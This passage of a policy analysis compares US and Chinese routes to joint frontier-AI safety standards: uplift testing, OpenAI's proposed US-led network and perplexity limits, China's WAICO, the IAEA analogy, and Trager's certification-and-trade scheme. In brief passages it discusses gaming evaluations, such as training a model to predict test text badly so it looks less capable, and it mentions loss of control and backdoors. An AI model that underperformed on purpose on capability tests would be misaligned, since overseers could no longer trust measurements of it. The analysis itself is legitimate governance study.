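| Who would write it | NIST, with companies and outside experts | TC260, with companies, universities and agencies |
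| What would make it binding | No federal law; in California, a developer's own published framework | CAC registration, or a mandatory national standard |
| Who would test | The developer and its auditor; CAISI if the developer agrees | The developer or a contractor, with checks by the CAC |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California; federal export controls at officials' discretion | Warnings, orders to fix the problem, suspension of the service |

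NIST has begun work on a method that might apply. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model. To measure it, researchers can give one group internet access and another both internet access and the model, then compare how well each does the same task.

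The result depends heavily on details that a standard would have to settle. Suppose 20 out of 100 biology students complete a difficult planning exercise with the internet alone, and 30 out of another 100 complete it with both the internet and the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a 50 per cent increase. The developer could release the model under a rule that allowed an uplift of up to 20 points, but not under one that allowed an increase of up to 20 per cent. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference runs from slightly below zero to about 22 points. Two countries could therefore use the same method and pass mark and still reach opposite verdicts by chance, unless the standard also required larger groups.

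Some of the expertise for writing such a test already exists. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST's consortium of outside organisations has a task group on chemical and biological security. CAISI has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of tests for whether models assist with dangerous chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that government experts helped decide its scope and question categories. CAISI and Scale signed their agreement in February 2025, and DualChem appeared 20 months later.

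An open standards committee could not safely publish the test questions, because they might help someone build a weapon and developers could train their models to pass. A joint standard would therefore have to describe the method and the pass mark, and leave the questions with each country's testers. Even the method is sensitive. Sheehan notes that in some areas, working out how to test for a dangerous capability is close to working out how to build it.

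Once the joint test existed, Washington would have trouble making companies take it. The accord commits companies to monitor for biological risks but lets them choose their own tests. California's law could penalise a developer that had promised to take the joint test and skipped it, but not one that had promised a weaker test. The maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties, and a smaller share for larger ones. Bad publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine. An easier federal option is procurement. NIST has announced that CAISI will support AI evaluation when the federal government buys AI systems, and an agency could refuse to buy any model that had not passed the joint test, though this would work only on companies that want government business.

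Beijing could make the test compulsory much more easily. Chinese law reserves mandatory national standards for matters such as health, safety and national security, and a test for biological weapons would clearly qualify. The CAC could also add the test to its registration process. But it could not simply add questions to the present standard, which doesn't list biological weapons as a separate risk. Under that standard, a model passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. A failure rate of one in twenty would be far too high for instructions on growing a pathogen, even if it may be tolerable for political insults.

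Refusals also matter less when a developer publishes the model itself, as many Chinese companies do, because users can then remove its safeguards. The test would have to measure what the model can do without them. In Delo, Lee and Hedlin describe a framework that the Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are preparing, which might help. It would sort models into those safe to publish in full, those that only vetted researchers should use at first, and those that the developer should hold back until a review is complete. This is close to the kind of safety threshold a joint standard would need, although it has no legal force.

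For now, officials in both countries use their own discretion in handling the models that worry them most. The Chinese government has sent officials from the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission into laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. American officials have used export controls. A written standard would make these decisions more predictable for companies, but officials may not want to give up some of their discretion.

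### Which risks both countries recognise

The two governments share several concerns. CAISI tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and China's framework also warns about such weapons. Both governments also worry about losing control of AI systems. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, and Lee and Hedlin report that the CAC recently called for safeguards against loss of control.

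The two countries differ most clearly on political content. A Chinese developer must show that its chatbot will not undermine the state, while the US Constitution would make a similar federal requirement almost impossible. The two countries' standards can also conflict directly, because CAISI's duties include looking for "malign foreign influence" in the models of rival countries. Repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan helps a Chinese chatbot pass at home but could count against it in a CAISI evaluation.

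A joint standard could leave out political content and cover only the dangers that both sides recognise. Even then, the drafters would have to choose their words carefully, because the Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials use it for both political stability and protection against accidents. A Chinese official could truthfully report that a model had passed its *anquan* assessment when most of the questions were about forbidden speech. American officials might wrongly conclude that someone had checked whether the model would help with biological weapons.

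### The main obstacle

One argument for a joint body is that national bodies prevent a common standard because each promotes its own rules. CAISI's official duties, which include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards, give this argument some support. CAISI also examines Chinese models for hidden backdoors, so in a joint body its Chinese counterparts would be exchanging test methods with the people who look for flaws in Chinese products.

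Still, nearly every country has a national standards body that promotes its own industry, and these bodies have agreed on thousands of international standards anyway. American and Chinese experts already work together on AI standards in SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. Competition between national bodies slows agreement and affects what goes into the standards, but it probably isn't the main problem.

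A stronger explanation is that neither government has a single body that can commit its developers. If CAISI and CnAISDA signed a joint standard, neither could require any company to follow it. A country can manage without such a body, as Britain does for plugs, if the bodies that write a standard, make it law and enforce it work together. In China they mostly do, and the agencies that hold the power mainly lack technical skill. They don't in the United States, because Congress has not given any federal agency the power to require a test.

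The remaining explanation is strategic rivalry. Sheehan thinks mutually binding agreements are probably impossible at present, because each government will do what it believes its own security requires. Rivalry also helps explain why the American institutions are weak, since officials who fear losing to China are reluctant to give a regulator power to delay American models. But rivalry does not always weaken these institutions. The White House was alarmed enough by Mythos to issue the June order on reviewing models before release, and a government may want strict tests at home whatever its rival does.

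Which obstacle matters most depends on the kind of standard. Rivalry is the main obstacle to a safety threshold. Even if Congress turned CAISI into a powerful regulator, a president who believed that "the Chinese won't pause" would not want it to hold back the best American model. Weak domestic systems are the bigger obstacle to a common test method or a format for reporting incidents, and each country can fix its own system without the other's consent. Lee and Hedlin note that a bill on reporting AI incidents has stalled in Congress. Passing it would do more for the incident channel than another round of talks about who each country's contact should be.

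## OpenAI's proposed US-led body and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Two larger bodies could write AI standards for many countries. OpenAI wants the United States to lead a network of national AI institutes, which China might join. China has already founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Each design centres on one of the two countries, which gives the other a reason not to join.

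### What OpenAI has proposed

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body for governing AI, with China as a member. *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, says he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He said it could be built by connecting CAISI with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating.

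OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added an incentive in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his Financial Times article, which proposed a forum that sets standards and "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". A country that broke the rules would presumably lose access. That threat would be serious for a country with no frontier developer, but much weaker for China, whose companies build their own models and give many of them away.

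OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, set out the company's plan in more detail. It asked the United States to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier AI, including recursive self-improvement. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026), the work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies, and would build on the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not on that list, although the post welcomes dialogue between the two powers, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). But OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes cooperation among institutes as a way for "democracies and like-minded nations" to share evaluations, which is hard to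 reconcile with Lehane's invitation to Beijing.

The September standards would cover how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. They would also cover human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review, and incident reporting, with common severity levels.

Automated research is hard to measure because companies don't agree on what counts. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* cites the Associated Press, which found that some leading companies call any AI feedback on model improvement recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Anthropic, which says its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopts, has been improving its models recursively for some time under the loose definition but may not have started under the strict one. A usable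 standard would have to count something narrower, such as the share of experiments that an AI system designs and runs without a human decision. Companies could game even that, for instance by having an employee approve every experiment without reading it.

Incident reporting is further along. Five days before the September post, OpenAI published a framework for investigating and disclosing unexpected model behaviour, along with six reports. Varghese writes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen into the framework's track for large investigations. But OpenAI decides which cases the public hears about, and an international standard would be worth little if every company kept that power.

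No government would have to adopt the standards, which, according to the post, "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". OpenAI takes the same position on American policy. It wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, but its *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* rejects a regulator that could block a release.

### A limit on development

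By November OpenAI was proposing something much closer to a safety threshold. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* describes a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for developers to agree on capability limits that none of them will cross until they have better ways to monitor their models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the call on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says they argued for common limits partly because OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and a shared rule would let developers be cautious without falling behind.

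Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number therefore means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures:

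| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The right-hand column is *e* raised to minus the log-perplexity, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms. The gap between a model that solved open problems and the next expected leap is only a few hundredths, so any limit would need very precise measurement.

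A big advantage of perplexity for a joint standard is that developers can measure it during training, whereas most safety tests come later. A rule about development has to apply before the model is finished. But OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own private code, so a Chinese developer could not compare its model with them unless OpenAI handed over the code or the developer handed over the model.

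A limit would also give developers near it a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, the opposite of the incentive most benchmarks create. A developer could train its model to predict the test text badly while leaving its other abilities intact. A trusted outsider would therefore have to hold the test text and keep it secret from every developer, including OpenAI.

Pachocki admits to other weaknesses. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could stay within the limit and still become more dangerous. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

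### Which half of the IAEA?

The IAEA sets safety standards to prevent accidents and protect people from radiation, and it separately applies safeguards to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Bloomberg's report combines these two jobs when it describes the IAEA as a body that "sets global safety standards for nuclear energy development to prevent weapons proliferation". The difference matters here because safety standards are mostly advisory and safeguards are binding.

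Under the IAEA's founding statute, the agency applies its safety standards to its own operations and to projects it assists. Other operators must follow them only if their government requires it, although many national regulators use them. The agency's safeguards rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The country then declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. If they find a serious breach, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

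| | IAEA safety standards | IAEA safeguards | OpenAI's September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Committees of national experts and the agency | States, by treaty and by agreement with the agency | CAISI, partner institutes and industry bodies |
| Legal force | Mostly advisory | Binding by treaty | None until a government adopts them |
| Who checks | National regulators, with IAEA reviews on request | IAEA inspectors | Whoever each government chooses |
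| Consequence of a breach | Whatever national law provides | A report to the Security Council | Whatever national law provides |

OpenAI's plan resembles the IAEA's safety standards. Altman's July version adds a condition similar to the IAEA's rule for assisted projects, since countries that wanted the technology would have to accept the standards that came with it. Neither version includes anything like inspectors with a right to enter laboratories, which is probably what most people picture when they hear a comparison with the IAEA.

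Copying the IAEA's safeguards would not solve the problem either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China to accept them, because it recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. Each has a voluntary agreement under which it decides which civilian sites the IAEA may inspect, and each can veto action by the Security Council. An AI agency built the same way could inspect a university in Brazil, but it could not inspect the leading American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent.

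### China's organisation

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and notes that the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding members, ten of them African and twelve Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant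 Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brought the total to 37. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that none of the original 29 belongs to the G7 or the European Union. China is the only signatory whose companies compete with the leading American developers, so a WAICO standard for frontier AI would in effect be a rule for Chinese companies, which Chinese regulators could already impose without WAICO.

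RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement by a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said before the founding that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Neither description includes any power to make members adopt its standards or guidelines.

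The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement does not say which organ would approve a standard or how members would vote. The voting rule will affect how far China can control the results. If each member has one vote, the other 36 could in principle outvote China. If decisions need consensus, China can block anything it dislikes, but so can any other member, including small ones such as Dominica. Under either rule, China could have a lot of influence if it supplies most of the staff and the first drafts, because small governments with few AI specialists will often accept someone else's competent draft.

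### Influence without legal authority

According to The Business Times, WAICO "does not need authority to shape artificial intelligence use globally". This could happen in at least three ways. The simplest is training. If Chinese experts teach Zambian officials how to test a chatbot, the officials will probably keep using the Chinese method, and it may later appear in Zambian regulations. The second is open models. A software company in Jakarta that builds its products on a free Chinese model will also tend to use the data formats and safety tools that work with it, and switching later will cost money. The third, and most direct, is procurement. A ministry can write a WAICO standard into its tenders, and American bidders would have to meet it too.

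None of these needs a treaty obligation, and they reinforce each other. They should work best for compatibility standards, which markets already help to enforce. For example, WAICO could plausibly settle how AI agents in its member countries identify themselves to government websites. These mechanisms would do little for frontier safety, because a buyer in Lusaka has no influence over a model that a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou never sells. Countries only began signing up to WAICO in July 2026, so even its influence over ordinary AI products is still a prediction.

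The United States, by contrast, leads Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Early members included Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The group issued a declaration in November 2026, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. VOA reported at the time that the United States and nine partners had signed an accord on supply chains for SI.

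Pax Silica's members have leverage that WAICO lacks, although Pax Silica does not write AI safety standards. A developer needs a very large number of advanced chips to train a frontier model, whether or not it sells the model abroad, and companies in a few countries control the most important steps in making those chips. In principle, the members could supply chips only to developers that met a safety standard. Robert Trager's proposal to restrict AI trade with countries that fall short of standards relies on similar leverage. But Washington already restricts chip exports to China for strategic reasons, so Chinese officials would find it hard to believe that a new condition was really about safety, particularly if meeting the standard did not get their companies any more chips.

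### Would either power join the other's body?

China has many reasons to distrust a US-led body, including some of OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI's September post argues that the United States should lead partly because of its "privileged global network position" in areas such as finance, trade and defence. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the post's further argument that American leadership would help decide whether AI strengthens the networks of the United States and its allies. This may well persuade people in Washington, but it gives China a reason to refuse. In March 2025, OpenAI also told the American government that the United States was "competing with a CCP determined to become the global leader by 2030". Exame reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies slow down, Chinese state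 media called it a disguised attempt to hold China back.

However, China has joined international bodies it did not found. It became a member of the IAEA in 1984, 27 years after the agency began work, and it takes part in ISO and the IEC. It has a vote in all three, and none is an office of a foreign government. CAISI is an office of the US Commerce Department with a duty to promote American dominance in AI standards, so Beijing would find it much harder to accept CAISI at the centre than an American chairman. A small secretariat in a third country, with American and Chinese co-chairs, would remove that problem. But the United States would then no longer lead the body, and OpenAI would lose its main argument to Washington.

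The Trump administration may not want the body either. Claims Journal notes that White House officials had previously rejected worldwide governance of AI. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, was a little more open in May. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* quotes him saying that the US and China shared some interests but that cooperation would be "a little bit limited". He thought they might agree on new cyber standards, since neither wants rogue actors to misuse AI.

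The United States seems even less likely to join WAICO. Joining would mean supporting a body that China founded and hosts, and whose members include Russia and Iran. American companies could still follow WAICO's standards if its members made them a condition of sale. Similarly, the United States has no vote in the EU, but OpenAI notes that US companies have signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

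### Who benefits, and who decides

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the standards it is calling for. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company already takes part in SC 42 and NIST's AI consortium and helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A company with people on every committee can steer a standard towards tests it already passes. It can also afford costs that smaller rivals cannot. A compulsory $5 million test programme would hardly matter to OpenAI but might bankrupt a start-up with $20 million in the bank.

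Keeping OpenAI out would be a mistake, because few people outside the leading companies have seen how the most capable models behave. OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular firms, countries or business models, and that both open and closed developers should have a say. A committee could go further by limiting each company to a small share of the votes and requiring someone independent of the developers to design and run the tests. Fixed costs could also rise with model size, so a start-up training a small model would pay almost nothing.

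A ceiling on capabilities would constrain the leading company first. If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70, a developer at 0.72 would soon have to stop, while one at 0.85 could keep improving for some time. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's November plan is simply a way to protect its position. The ceiling might also appeal to Beijing, since companies that are behind would have a chance to catch up. However, the rule for lifting the limit could favor one company. If developers may go further only once they have a certain monitoring technique, a company that has patented it or kept it secret could move ahead while everyone else waited.

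OpenAI says each government would decide whether to adopt the standards. For the September plan, this is a good answer to the objection that an international committee would take decisions away from elected governments, because a common way of measuring automated research takes no decision away from anyone. But it also means a government can ignore the standards whenever they become inconvenient.

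The objection is much stronger against limits on development. In another September document, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". A committee that could stop development would have power over a country's economy and defence, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept that from a body whose decisions it could not veto. If both had a veto, the committee could act only when both already wanted to slow down. That would still be useful, because each might be willing to stop only if it knew the other was stopping too.

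### Recognising each other's standards

The two networks may not need to merge, since mutual recognition would let each side keep its own institutions while accepting some of the other's work. Each could accept the other's test results, so that American officials would trust a Chinese laboratory's report on a model it tested using an American method. Or each could accept the other's standard as good enough, so that a model that passed in China would not have to pass again in the United States.

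Rival countries can cooperate on regulation, as the American and Chinese aviation authorities did in 2017. They agreed on procedures for giving credit to each other's approvals of aircraft designs, while keeping their own rules and the right to ask further questions. OpenAI also cites aviation as a field in which countries share standards without giving up authority. At the company level, OpenAI supports Appia, an effort to make safety practices "interoperable across organizations, jurisdictions, and the supply chain".

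Incident reports are the easiest place to start. If the US-led network grades incidents from 1 to 5 and WAICO uses "minor", "serious" and "critical", officials need only a short table matching the grades. Neither side has to change its system, and officials in Beijing would know how serious an American grade 5 incident was. Test results are harder, because each side has to trust the other's laboratories. They could build some of that trust by separately testing the same openly published model and comparing scores. Chinese developers have released many suitable models, so neither side would have to hand over a secret one.

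Safety thresholds are the worst candidates for mutual recognition. If one network allows a model to give useful help with 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests and the other allows 1 in 100, recognising the thresholds as equal would let developers choose the weaker one and ignore the stricter one. Each side could prevent this by recognising the other's certificates only for companies based in the other's territory, but it would still admit models that fail its own test.

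Kenya could be one of the first countries that has to compare certificates from the two networks. Its institute is one of the ten that OpenAI wants in the US-led network, and its government signed the WAICO agreement. A Kenyan ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese model could find that each has a certificate for the same risk, but based on different tests. Kenya and other countries in that position would have good reason to press both networks for at least a common test method, since most of them cannot afford to repeat the tests themselves.

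## Trager's proposal to certify countries and restrict AI trade with the rest

OpenAI's September plan and WAICO both leave countries free to ignore their standards. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, Robert Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a body whose members would stop trading AI technology with countries that fall short of its standards. He thinks China and the United States would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. That is doubtful for the United States, because most of its trading partners would find it very expensive to give up American technology.

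### From a summit declaration to a trade ban

Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Governments would instead found the body he proposes through a declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting, as the G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. He thinks they could do this within months. Writing the standards would probably take longer. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but no common benchmark exists.

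The members would agree on the standards, and each would write them into its own law. Trager suggests banning models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. The standards could also require governments to make their companies accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations, and to allow recursive self-improvement only if it is strictly supervised and can be stopped.

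Under jurisdictional certification, Trager's body would assess whether a country regulates its firms to an agreed standard instead of inspecting the firms itself, so no company would have to admit foreign inspectors. The body would certify the countries that pass and publicly name those that fail.

Aviation already works in much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground planes, but if a country's oversight falls short of its standards, American regulators can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. An airline that loses its American routes has a strong reason to press its government to improve oversight. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also describes the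 help given to states that fall short, such as the training that experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States ran in Kyrgyzstan after ICAO audited it in 2016.

For AI, the penalty would be a loss of trade. Members could refuse AI products and services from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries. They could also refuse to send those countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. Trager's examples of what members could withhold are Dutch lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan.

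He is less clear about how strict the ban would be. He first writes that the body would ask its members to exchange AI technology only with states that meet its criteria, but later describes the refusal to trade as something members could choose. A voluntary scheme is easy for a government to join because it can still buy from whomever it likes, but that also means the scheme puts little pressure on outsiders.

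The body could check whether countries were complying by collecting data from the companies that supply frontier developers with computing power. For example, a cloud company's records might show that a customer had used 20,000 chips for three months, while the regulator in the customer's country had no record of a new model. Leading developers could also agree to share information directly with the body.

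### What has changed since 2023

Most of these mechanisms come from the 2023 paper, in which Trager and eleven co-authors proposed an International AI Organization. It too would have certified countries, and its members would have restricted imports from and exports to uncertified countries. Its standards could have required licences for training a model with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, for companies that use large amounts of computing power to train models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The two numerical thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 chips will reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days.

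In 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading countries had begun to regulate AI and thought licensing was likely to follow within a few years. An international body would then have aligned their rules. But no US federal law requires a developer even to test a model. The biggest change is therefore that the body Trager proposes now would have to persuade the leading countries to regulate in the first place, which is much harder, and it would have to rely mostly on the threat to trade.

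The 2023 paper also included more specific options for enforcement, one of which was to certify a country only if its own law restricted AI trade with uncertified countries. Normally, when a state breaks an agreement, each of the others would prefer that someone else punish it. Under this rule the punishment would be automatic, and a government that didn't want to impose it would have to get the rule changed. A drawback noted in the paper is that the departure of a few important markets could set off a cascade of others.

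They supported the link to trade by citing research that found international treaties were much more likely to achieve their economic and social aims when they had a trade component. But governments may attach trade penalties mainly to rules they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would explain less of the treaties' success.

Between the two proposals, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three more ambitious plans: a non-proliferation regime, a verification regime and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible for AI. The 2026 article leaves that question open and recommends something governments could start sooner and build on later.

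### When joining pays

The incentive to join can be written as a simple condition. A state joins if

*T* > *C* + *L*

where *T* is the value of the AI trade it would lose by staying out, *C* is the cost of complying, and *L* is the value of any lead in AI that it would give up by following the standards. The table below applies this to three states. All the numbers are invented, in billions of dollars a year. They assume that the state's trading partners have joined and really would cut it off, and that the United States and China each decide without knowing what the other will do.

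| State | Trade lost outside (*T*) | Compliance (*C*) | Lead given up (*L*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized importer | 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 > 2, joins |
| United States | 150 | 10 | 200 | 150 < 210, stays out |
| China | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60 > 40, joins |

The importer has no lead to lose, so its choice is easy. Whether the United States joins depends almost entirely on *L*, the value of its lead, which nobody can measure. A president would join if they valued the lead at 130, but not at 150.

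*L* also depends on what the rival does. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact can work without trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Suppose American officials put *L* at 200 mainly because they fear China will overtake them. If they knew China was joining, they might lower it to 100. The cost of joining would then be 110, less than 150, so the United States would join. The founding declaration could therefore make each power's membership take effect only when the other's does.

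So far the partners have lost nothing by threatening to cut off trade, but a country that stops buying from a large supplier also hurts itself. Suppose that $15 billion of the importer's $20 billion in AI trade is with the United States, $3 billion with China and $2 billion with everyone else. These proportions follow The Korea Times' estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, although shares of computing capacity are not the same as shares of trade. Suppose too that the ban is strict, so members may trade AI only with each other, and that all the smaller countries have joined.

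| Large powers already in | Importer's loss if it stays out | Importer's cost if it joins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 + 18 = 20 | Stays out |
| China only | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 15 = 17 | Stays out |
| United States only | 2 + 15 = 17 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Joins |
| Both | 20 | 2 | Joins |

With these numbers, the importer joins only after the United States does. This is a serious problem for Trager's argument, because he expects the partners' membership to help bring in the United States, but under a strict ban the partners would wait for the United States to join first.

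A group of importers that did go first would struggle to stay together. Suppose the United States stands to lose 150 in all, 15 from each of ten importers, and that China has joined, so the United States will join if it would lose more than 110 by staying out. If three of the ten quietly keep buying American chips and models, the American loss falls to 105, and the United States is better off outside. Each importer has a reason to be one of the three, because it would avoid losing 15 and still get the same protection from dangerous AI as the countries that stopped buying.

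### Would Washington and Beijing join?

The partners would find a narrower condition of sale easier to maintain than a ban on a whole country. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. An American company could meet these requirements even if its government refused to join any international scheme, so the importers would lose only the products of companies that didn't comply. Conditions of sale would still miss models that developers use only internally.

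LaForge and Orr want these countries to have a common agenda ready for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The summit would also be a natural occasion for the founding declaration Trager wants.

The American government seems very unlikely to join now. Trump opposes "globalist" rules and would probably object to a body that could mark the United States as unsafe. His adviser David Sacks said in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Critics of international agreements also object on grounds of sovereignty. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which attacks an earlier call by AI company employees for an international effort to pace AI development, argues that no one could verify China's compliance,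 so an agreement would slow only the United States.

Trager's plan answers part of this objection. Americans would write and enforce their own law, and no committee would have to set the speed of research. Foreign governments would also see fewer of the companies' secrets than international inspectors would. But the trade ban is meant to pressure Congress to agree, so a critic of international pressure would still object, even though Congress could vote no.

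The United States could also punish the countries that tried to cut it off. The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control supplies that American AI companies would find hard to replace, which gives them more leverage over Washington than the importer in the tables has. But they also rely on the United States for their defence. Taiwan's government would have to be extremely worried about AI to withhold exports from the country whose help it would most need in a war with China.

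In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee Kwang-hyung cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Lee argues that the balance could quickly reverse if Washington slowed down and Beijing did not. A president may therefore fight harder to keep a small lead than a large one.

China is a better prospect for membership. It has less of a lead to give up, and Lee points out that its leaders have their own reason to control AI that might hack state institutions or cause disorder. China also accepts international standards as a condition of access in aviation, where it recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. However, Trager and colleagues conceded in 2023 that the great powers share more interests in aviation and atomic energy than in AI. China's choice will also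 depend on what it would gain from membership, and the United States already withholds the most valuable benefit, advanced chips, for other reasons.

### Chip controls already serve another purpose

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it both loosened and tightened the controls in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The conditions include customer screening and independent testing of the chips in the United States. An official said such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

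On 16 November BIS tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot buy. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China or about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because BIS thinks dealers there may divert them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

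These controls weaken Trager's plan because a penalty encourages compliance only if complying can end it. China could adopt every safety standard the body wrote and still be refused the chips. In the earlier illustration, China would lose 60 by staying out. Suppose 35 of this is trade the United States already blocks. The body can then threaten only the remaining 25, which is less than the 40 China would lose by joining, so China stays out.

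The best reply is to offer the lost trade as a reward for certification. If certification restored the blocked 35, China would again be 60 worse off staying out than joining, so it would join. Under the January rule, Washington lets China buy some powerful chips if certain conditions are met, and certification could become another condition. But China would need a firm promise, and the 2023 paper predicts that certification would be necessary but not sufficient for such exports. American officials who believe that chips decide the race would be reluctant to promise more.

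Import restrictions might work better as leverage, because American controls already limit chip exports to China. Members could make Chinese AI products' access to their markets depend on certification, and they could offer that access without asking the United States to loosen its chip controls.

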